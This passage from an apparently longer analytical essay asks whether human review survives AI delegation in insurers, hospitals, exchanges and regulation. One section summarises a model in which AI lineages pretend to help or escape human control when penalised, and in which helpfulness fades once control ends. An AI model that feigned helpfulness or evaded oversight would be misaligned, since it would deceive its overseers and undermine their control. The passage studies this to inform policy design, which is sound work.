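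| Files and procedures that people can use | Yes | New software, forms and deadlines |
| Power to order a return | Yes | Courts, voters or owners whom firms have to obey |

Of the ways a human-run alternative can disappear, only the closure of the last firms with human sign-off requires market selection. If ten insurers all choose to delegate to AI, they can lose their adjusters' skills within a generation. They can also redesign their claims files for machines and promise customers payment within minutes, which leaves no time for a person to read the files. A government might lose the power to reverse delegation if it came to depend on the firms it would have to regulate, or if its citizens lost influence as AI replaced them as workers and taxpayers, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

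The two explanations differ on whether anyone would prepare for a return to human-run work. Under deliberate choice, a board that foresees a high K can keep a few adjusters in reserve, though it may hope that a rival will pay to keep some and that it can hire them later. Under selection, the cost of a reserve slows the firm's growth until the reserve is needed.

### When skill fades with AI use

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) shows how lost skill can hold a population in a state that suits nobody. Each person in the model works either unaided or with AI. The benefit of working unaided equals the person's skill, which rises towards 1 with practice and decays towards 0 while they rely on AI. Working with AI gives a fixed benefit b, minus a penalty that grows to as much as 0.25 as more people use it, because their output becomes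 more alike and so less valuable. People tend to copy those who benefit more, and occasionally switch at random.

In the simplest version of the model, everyone who works unaided gets a payoff equal to the population's average skill. As AI improves, b rises, but most people keep working unaided until b reaches about 0.925, when nearly everyone switches to AI. If b later falls, they don't switch back until it drops to about 0.325. At a b of 0.5, each person's payoff would be about 1 if nobody used AI and about 0.25 if everybody did, yet a population that already uses AI would keep using it.

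Random switching acts as re-entry in this model, because it keeps a few people working unaided whom others can copy.

The trap is much smaller when Frigerio and colleagues track each person's skill individually, because people who still work unaided stay good at it even if average skill falls. In a run where skills adjust about as fast as people change their way of working, the two thresholds are 0.79 and 0.96, so at a b of 0.5 the population goes back to unaided work. If skills adjust nearly three times as fast as people switch, the range between the thresholds disappears. The population may then divide into highly skilled people and others who can do little without AI.

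More varied AI output makes widespread AI use harder to reverse, because it weakens the penalty for using the same tool as everyone else. In one example, this lowers the threshold for returning from 0.79 to 0.65 but hardly changes the threshold for adopting.

The trap also depends on people copying whatever earns the most today. Frigerio and colleagues cite estimates that unused cognitive skills lose half their strength in weeks to months. If the figure is three months and skill returns at the same rate, then at a b of 0.5, someone who gave up AI would earn more than the remaining users after about five weeks of practice. A person who looked ahead would accept five weeks of lower earnings, so this kind of lock-in fits imitation better than deliberate choice. But the model assumes that anyone can relearn a skill just by practising. Frigerio and colleagues acknowledge that relearning may become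 harder after long disuse, and a trainee adjuster would also need somebody to tell him which of his decisions were wrong.

### A cost that never rises again

*The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models a one-way change in working arrangements rather than skills. Doctors in a hospital can ignore an AI tool, use it only where it saves them time, or reorganise their work around it. The running example is software that writes up consultations. A doctor who uses it to see more patients gets little help while the booking system and her colleagues still follow the old timetable. Reorganising therefore becomes easier only while adoption across the hospital is above a threshold. In the model, it never becomes harder again, even if the doctors go back to their old ways.

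Full adoption can sustain itself once each doctor's share of the hospital-wide benefit exceeds

(cost of full use − cost of partial use) + (private gain from partial use − private gain from full use).

In an example with invented numbers, reorganising for full use initially costs 6 and brings a private gain of 1, while partial use costs 1 and brings a private gain of 3. The shared benefit has to exceed 7 at first, but only 1 once the reorganising cost has fallen to zero. If the benefit is 5 and the reorganising cost falls by 30% a year, a rule that made every doctor reorganise for about 14 months would be enough for full use to continue after the rule ended. If the rule ended sooner, the doctors would drift back to partial use, although the next attempt would start with a lower reorganising cost.

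Ercole welcomes this effect because even a failed pilot makes the next one easier. Repeated failures can still do harm if doctors' trust in the hospital's promise to share the gains declines faster than pilots get easier.

Ercole assumes that the cost never rises again, and has not yet fitted the model to data. A hospital that went back to its old timetable for ten years would presumably face much of the disruption again if it then readopted the new one. The doctors also still make the medical decisions, so full adoption here is not delegation. The model still fairly describes what might happen to an insurer's forms, software and deadlines. Once these suit machines, delegation could continue even if its benefits fell sharply.

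### Colonoscopists after exposure to AI

The best-known evidence that AI weakens professional skill comes from bowel examinations. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the system was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

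Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 and suggests that workload might explain the result.

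Another reason for doubt is that even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also less than before the system arrived. The difference is not statistically significant, but such a fall would be expected if the patients or the workload had changed. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance AI had already weakened.

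In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the result as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and pay more attention to other parts of the job. They say this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

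A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
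| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. But the two studies don't clearly contradict each other, because the Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

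The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that learning with AI improved trainees' later examinations, though they assessed only six doctors.

These doctors were all still examining patients. An adjuster who hadn't opened a file for ten years would presumably have lost much more skill, so these studies can't show how large K would be after human review had disappeared.

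### Trading floors

Stock and futures exchanges offer a longer record. In early 1997, traders in the pits of LIFFE, London's futures exchange, handled most of the trade in futures on German government bonds. By late 1998, almost all of it had moved to an electronic exchange in Frankfurt. LIFFE survived by switching to electronic trading and had closed its financial pits by the end of 2000. Customers moved first and LIFFE's managers followed, so selection and choice both played a part. The shift was fast partly because traders want to be where others already trade, which is one of the sources of increasing returns that Arthur describes.

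In 2023 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was the only one of 13 registered US exchanges that still used floor traders, according to the University at Buffalo (2023). The number of floor brokers had fallen from about 2,000 a few decades earlier to a few hundred by 2020, and about 80% of trading was already electronic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020).

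On 23 March 2020 the NYSE closed its trading floor because of COVID-19 and continued trading electronically. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compare affected stocks with others and find that the gap between buying and selling prices widened and pricing errors grew. On this evidence, floor traders were still improving the market.

Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails*, find the opposite for the auction that sets each day's closing price. While the trading floor was closed, the volume of orders already matched five minutes before the end of trading rose from 56% to 84% of the final total. The exchange's published forecasts of the closing price also became more accurate. All these gains disappeared when the floor reopened.

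The two results are compatible. Floor brokers had near-exclusive access to the auction in its last ten minutes, and the published forecasts left out their orders until five minutes before the close. Closing the floor removed both the brokers and this privilege. Hu and Murphy estimate that fees for the brokers' special orders earned the NYSE an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018, so the floor may have survived as much because of the exchange's rules as the traders' judgement.

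The closure was also a weak test of removing people, because the exchange's designated market makers, who must maintain orderly trading in particular stocks, kept working from elsewhere. Floor brokers are only roughly comparable to adjusters, since they handle clients' orders rather than approve an algorithm's decisions.

The floor partially reopened on 26 May with about 80 brokers, a quarter of the total, according to SIFMA (2020), a trade association. The next day, orders that only floor brokers could place made up 30% of closing auction volume, by the exchange's own figures (NYSE, 2020). The brokers, the building and the rules that gave the brokers work had all survived the nine-week closure. Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* reports that the exchange's market share did not fall significantly during that time.

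In the same article, Ed Tilly, who ran the options exchange Cboe, says a trading floor would close for good once customers found that its brokers no longer helped them, and management would not have to make the decision. Tilly was describing selection among ways of trading within an exchange that survives.

### What had survived when people came back

Some organisations have returned to human work after much longer gaps, or after deciding they had automated too much. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The following month, after the workers' union challenged the cuts and said that calls were increasing, the bank reversed the decision and admitted that the jobs had not been redundant. The bank could easily go back because the employees were still available, and the union had enough power to force it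 to do so.

The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality and that the company would hire people again, though it kept the AI assistant. Klarna could do this because other companies still employed human agents. If every company had automated at once, Klarna would have had to train its recruits from scratch.

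By 2014, Toyota had some workers in Japan making car parts by hand again, so they would understand the process well enough to improve the machines. The company still had craftsmen such as Mitsuru Kawai, who had worked there for about half a century and could teach the younger staff.

The US Naval Academy announced in 1998 that it would drop its course on navigating by the stars, then brought it back in 2015 because of worries that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. The skill had become rare there, but the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, because merchant officers needed it to pass the Coast Guard's licensing exam.

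These cases probably make returning look easier than it is. People write about organisations that went back, and most of those still had a human-run alternative. An organisation that wanted to return but couldn't may leave no public record.

In the 2000s, the US nuclear weapons programme had to resume making Fogbank, a classified material it had last produced in the 1980s. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, the agency in charge had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. The agency spent $69 million on the problem and fell a year behind schedule. Even after engineers reconstructed the method, the material came out wrong. They eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity that the earlier workers had not known was important.

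## Policies that change survival and policies that change decisions

Governments can act before human sign-off disappears, which may be easier than restoring it later. But a policy that persuades boards to keep sign-off may not help cautious firms survive, and vice versa.

### What each policy alters

A tax on delegation affects both what boards choose and how fast their firms grow. A warning about AI errors doesn't cost firms money, so it has an effect only if someone acts on it.

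The table assumes that all boards face the same payoffs and play once.

| Policy | If boards choose deliberately | If firms only grow or shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on delegation, or subsidy for sign-off | No effect until it exceeds the gain from delegating | Slows the decline at any size, and reverses it above the growth gap |
| Tax on all profits | No effect | Slows the decline |
| Liability for errors | Weak if claims arrive late | No effect until courts award damages |
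| Licence that requires sign-off | Works if boards expect enforcement | Stops delegators from selling |
| Public contracts only for insurers with sign-off | Matters to boards that want the contracts | Moves growth in proportion to the government's spending |
| Warnings and pledges | Work if boards had misjudged their own payoffs | No effect unless customers or investors respond |

The tax on all profits separates the two mechanisms most clearly. Suppose insurers with sign-off earn 12% on their capital, delegators earn 17%, and both reinvest everything. A 40% tax leaves them with 7.2% and 10.2%. Delegating still pays better, so no board changes its decision. But the growth gap narrows from five percentage points to three, and insurers with sign-off take 146 years instead of 88 to fall from 90% of the market to 10%.

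Liability works badly when errors take years to discover. If each year's delegation leads to court claims worth 1.5 points eight years later, a board with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 values those claims at about 0.65 points. It still delegates, because delegating gains it a full point in the original insurers' game. Under selection, a delegator that grows 5% a year faster than its rivals would gain almost 50% on them before the first claim reached court. A government could bring the cost forward by making insurers set money aside for future claims in the year they delegate.

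Published error rates are harder to classify because their effect depends on who reads them. They work through deliberate choice if boards read them and change their decisions, but through market selection if customers read them and move to a safer insurer, since that changes which firms grow.

### Support smaller than the growth gap

Suppose there is no profit tax, and the government instead pays insurers with sign-off an annual subsidy worth 3% of their capital. Under selection, the growth gap between the two kinds of insurer falls from five points to two, so the decline from 90% to 10% takes 220 years instead of 88. In a one-shot game, a board still earns two points more by delegating, whatever its rivals do, so every insurer delegates as soon as it would have without the subsidy.

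Support above five points reverses both results, but at very different speeds. With a six-point subsidy, boards that can rehire cheaply bring back sign-off at their next meeting. Under selection alone, the same subsidy lets insurers with sign-off grow only one point faster than delegators, so they take 439 years to go from 10% to 90% of the market.

Real boards face different payoffs, so even a small subsidy would influence some decisions. If the gain from delegating ranged evenly from zero to ten points across insurers, a three-point subsidy would keep 30% of them from delegating.

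A three-point charge on delegators has the same effect on market shares as a three-point subsidy for sign-off, because shares depend only on the difference in growth between the two groups. But when 90% of the market still uses sign-off, the subsidy costs 2.7% of the industry's capital a year, whereas the charge raises 0.3%.

Persuasion can also delay the decline of sign-off if selection is slow. If sign-off has fallen to half the market and a campaign convinces insurers with half of the delegated business to bring it back, sign-off's share rises to 75%. With a 5% growth gap, insurers that use sign-off then lose ground, and its share is back to 50% after 22 years. With a 50% gap, the campaign's effect lasts about two years. The effect could also end much sooner if the persuaded boards looked at their accounts and changed their minds.

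### Rules that leave some firms out

The storm insurers from the game models can show what happens when a rule covers only some competitors. Each insurer sells 20,000 policies at £40, and each policy costs £20 to serve. If a law requires insurer A to use adjusters but exempts insurer B, A's cost per policy rises by £6.

| | A's sales | B's sales | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
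| No rule | 20,000 | 20,000 | £40 | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Rule covers A only | 16,000 | 22,000 | £42 | £256,000 | £484,000 |
| Rule covers both | 18,000 | 18,000 | £44 | £324,000 | £324,000 |

Under the partial rule, B picks up half of the sales that A loses, an effect economists call leakage. With ten insurers in the same kind of market and a rule that covered only one of them, the nine exempt rivals would pick up 90% of the sales it lost.

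This shift doesn't require any firm to grow or close, because B chooses to sell more. Selection then adds to the shift, because B has more profit to reinvest. If covered insurers started with 80% of a market and exempt ones grew 5% a year faster, the covered share would fall to 50% in 28 years.

Carbon pricing is the best place to look for measured leakage, because some countries charge firms for emissions and others don't. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) reports that firm-level studies of the EU's emissions trading system have found limited evidence that production moved abroad, although some sectors seem more at risk of losing investment. These findings suggest less leakage than the insurance example does. However, the carbon price was low for much of the system's history, and the industries most exposed to foreign competition received many of their permits free. A charge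 high enough to stop firms delegating to AI might drive away more business.

Leakage can be worse when rules overlap. *Competing firms, competing regulators* (2026) cites research from 2012 that found severe leakage where strict regional limits sat inside a uniform federal standard. Such a standard might require each insurer to have a person review half of its claims nationwide. If a state with a fifth of an insurer's claims then required review of every claim, the insurer could cut its review rate elsewhere to 37.5% and still meet the national average, so the state's rule would move adjusters around the country without adding any.

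Proposals for AI policy face the same problem. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that taxes on data centres would encourage firms to move their computing to places with lower taxes, unless governments adopted the taxes together. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a cap on the computing that AI companies use to run their models, with tradable permits. It expects companies to relocate if they have to buy the permits, so it would allocate them free, based on energy efficiency. No one has measured this "AI leakage", so the proposal relies on the comparison with carbon.

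The design of a rule affects how easily firms can avoid it. An insurer can move its AI system to another country within days, but it cannot move the houses it insures. A rule based on where customers buy their policies should therefore be harder to avoid than a tax on the computers that process claims.

### Requiring a person to oversee the system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, and override or stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

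This is close to real human oversight, but the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision in advance. It also leaves out many decisions. Its high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not settling storm claims, so the ten insurers could delegate their claims without breaking Article 14.

Nobody can yet evaluate the results, because the EU postponed these duties shortly before most of them were due to start. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than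 originally planned.

Postponing a law can change boards' decisions long before the law applies. In the earlier example, a board that expected compulsory sign-off in two years kept its adjusters if it thought the law had at least about a 40% chance of coming into force. If the government postponed the law by another year, that threshold would rise to about 62%, because the board could delegate profitably for longer and would pay to rehire later. The board might well expect another postponement after seeing the first.

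A law can also require human oversight without giving the overseers any influence. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews 41 such policies and finds two flaws. People often can't do what the policies ask of them, because they defer to an algorithm when it is wrong or override it when it is right. Having a person present can also make an unreliable algorithm seem acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid blame for its mistakes. Green told the Financial Times that overseers must also review many cases on tight schedules, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

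Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would be able to review both first. A regulator could gather similar evidence on insurers by planting wrong recommendations in adjusters' files. Airports already test their security staff this way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of ordinary luggage. An adjuster who clears a file every ninety seconds would probably miss most of the planted errors.

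European courts have also started to question whether an employee's signature is enough to make a decision human. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people some protection against significant decisions made solely by machines. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore can't be sure of avoiding the rule by having an employee approve the outcome the score points to.

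### Two people on a train

Railways have much longer experience with mandatory staffing. In April 2024, the US Federal Railroad Administration required at least two crew members on most trains, with exceptions including some operations by smaller railways. When the agency proposed a similar rule in 2016, it admitted that it had no reliable statistics showing whether one-person crews were safer or less safe than larger crews.

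In 2013, an unattended oil train that one man had been operating rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. Canada quickly required two-person crews on trains carrying dangerous goods, but its accident investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the crash.

An earlier dispute shows that rules and contracts can keep people in place for many years against strong commercial pressure, even after their work has disappeared. Firemen shovelled coal on steam locomotives, and union agreements and some state laws kept them on trains after diesel engines had replaced steam. In 1963, a federal arbitration board allowed railways to phase out about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. The dispute doesn't show whether people kept in place this way still catch errors.

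Train-crew rules also cover only part of the freight industry, because they don't apply to lorries. If driverless lorries become common, a railway that has to pay two crew members per train could lose freight to lorry firms that pay no drivers. The total number of people watching over freight might then fall faster than it would have with one person on each train.

### When penalties favour pretending

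A firm that faces a large fine for dropping oversight can either restore oversight or pretend to. Lo and Zhao analyse a similar choice in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, but the competitors in their model are lineages of AI systems (families that share a design) rather than firms.

People in the model try to stop the spread of AI systems that serve only their own replication. If they classify a system as self-serving, they apply a penalty that reduces the number of copies it produces. A lineage can respond by carrying on as before, helping people, only appearing to help, or escaping human control. The last three reduce its growth by 10%, 15% and 20% respectively. People misclassify 10% of the systems that carry on as before or help people. The table shows how fast each lineage grows, where 1 is the growth of a self-serving lineage without any penalty.

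| Penalty | Self-serving | Helpful | Appears helpful | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Helpful lineages grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12.3% and 55.6%. A weaker penalty doesn't make up for the growth they lose by helping. A stronger one harms helpful systems that people misclassify so much that pretending becomes the better strategy.

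More accurate checks would remove the upper limit on the penalty. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, even a 100% penalty would favour real help if people misclassified 5% of systems instead of 10%, but no penalty of any size would do so if they misclassified 30%.

Insurers may face a similar choice. An adjuster who signs files without reading them resembles a lineage that appears helpful, and a move to an exempt jurisdiction resembles escape. If inspectors sometimes fined insurers whose adjusters did read the files, heavy fines could encourage insurers to fake the review. But Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out selection through the organisations that develop and deploy AI, so a regulator can't use their percentages to set fines for firms.

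In their model, success under control can also fade once control ends. If people then support AI systems without regard to how they behave, helpful lineages still grow more slowly because they help, and they get nothing in return. Suppose helping reduces growth by 5% per training cycle and there are 50 cycles in a human generation. After one generation, the ratio of helpful to self-serving systems falls to about 8% of its starting value. If 99% of systems were helpful when control ended, about 88% would still be helpful a generation later, but only 37% after two. An observer who checked after one generation could easily conclude that control was no longer needed.

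### Making checks affordable

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies how the cost of checking affects the behaviour of AI developers and their users. A developer earns 4 each round that a user adopts its system, and making the system safe costs it 0.5 a round. Some users always adopt, some never do, and some check the system and stop using it if it proves unsafe. Users and developers tend to copy more successful members of their own group.

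Even when fines are low, a few users who check can give developers a reason to be safe. With a fine of 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round from users who never check. Users who check leave after the first of ten rounds, so the unsafe developer earns an average of 0.39 a round from them. A safe developer earns 3.5 a round from both groups. If everyone else adopts without checking, the safe developer earns more once about 11% of users check.

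But once every developer is safe, checking looks like a waste of money, so users stop doing it and unsafe development becomes profitable again. In simulations with the same low fine, safe development prevails when checks are cheap. When a check costs 0.5 a round, safe development and checking rise and fall in cycles. At a cost of 1, most users end up avoiding AI and developers stop making it safe.

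A fine above 0.5 makes universal safe adoption stable even if nobody checks. But if unsafe AI harms its users, it is also stable for nobody to adopt AI and no developer to make it safe, however large the fine. Affordable checks still help determine which outcome a market reaches.

Safety was more robust in a version where users and developers learned from their own results instead of copying others. They occasionally tried other strategies, so checking never disappeared. When they chose at random 10% of the time, 56% of developers still made safe systems at a checking cost of 2.

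Nobody goes out of business in this model, so it can't show whether a careful developer would survive a long period of losses. It does suggest that auditors could help customers who can't see how an insurer decides their claims.

### Audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois passed the first US state law to require independent audits of leading AI developers. Under the law, SB 315, audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a summary of each audit within 30 days of receiving it.

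The fines are too small to change a large developer's payoffs much. They go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $3 million about every 23 minutes. If the law changes developers' behaviour, it will probably do so through what the audits reveal to customers, investors and rivals.

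Rivals could use the audits to see whether a developer is still holding back. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits check whether a company follows its own safety framework. A developer that promises little can pass easily. If Anthropic had been audited this way after it weakened its pledge to pause, the auditor would have measured it against the weaker pledge.

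The audit rule applies only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). A new company could therefore train an equally powerful model and avoid an audit until its revenue passed $500 million. This advantage is modest if an audit costs little compared with training a model, but it would be larger if auditors could delay a release.

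Geography may be less of a problem than it is for factories. Dougherty (2026) reports an estimate by lawmakers that Illinois, California and New York, which have related AI safety laws, make up about 40% of the US AI market. A developer that offers the same model everywhere can't easily have a safety framework for Illinois alone, and giving up the state's customers could cost more than an audit. However, only Illinois requires the audits. New York lawmakers dropped a similar requirement from their own law after months of negotiations in which, according to NYU Stern, the industry had a strong influence.

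### Paying for a reserve of human skill

A government that can't keep human sign-off common could try to keep it from disappearing. An insurer might send a random tenth of its claims to adjusters and let AI settle the rest. If reviewing every claim slows its growth by 5% a year, reviewing a tenth might slow it by 0.5%. Selection would then take ten times as long to remove such insurers as those that review every claim. The sample would also show how often the AI makes mistakes.

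Whether a reserve is worth its cost depends on how likely the insurer is to need it. In the original game, full sign-off costs one point a year, so a tenth of it costs about 0.1. Suppose conditions change so that sign-off becomes two points a year better than delegation, which is worth 20 points in total at a discount factor of 0.9. An insurer without adjusters keeps delegating, because rebuilding its review team would cost 30 points. An insurer with a reserve can use its experienced adjusters to train the rest of the team. If the training costs 6 points, the insurer gains 14 by returning to sign-off. The reserve is therefore worth keeping if such a change has more than about a 0.7% chance of happening each year.

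Boards may still keep too little, because customers also gain from a way back that they don't pay for.

Lo and Zhao find a similar shortfall when they model people who either stay independent of AI or come to rely on it. Independence lowers reproduction by 30% in normal times but protects people if AI systems fail. Selection favours a share of independent people equal to the chance of a failure in each human generation divided by this reduction. If the chance is 12%, the share is 40%, which is just enough to keep AI under control in one of their examples. If better technology cuts the chance to 3%, the share drops to 10%. Selection therefore preserves less independence as AI becomes more reliable, even if society would still need that independence in an emergency.

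The US government already pays for a reserve of this kind. American crews make US-flagged ships expensive to run, but the government wants ships and trained sailors available in wartime. Through the Maritime Security Program, it pays the owners of 60 commercial ships about $5 million per ship each year to keep them under the US flag. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office reported that a US-flagged ship cost $6.2 million to $6.5 million more per year to run than a foreign one. The payment didn't cover all of that, but laws that reserve some government cargo for US ships made up part of the shortfall.

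The US-flagged fleet in international trade still shrank from 199 ships in 1990 to 82 in 2017. The agency that runs the programme estimated that 11,768 qualified sailors were available, about 1,800 fewer than the country would need to crew its ships through a long war.
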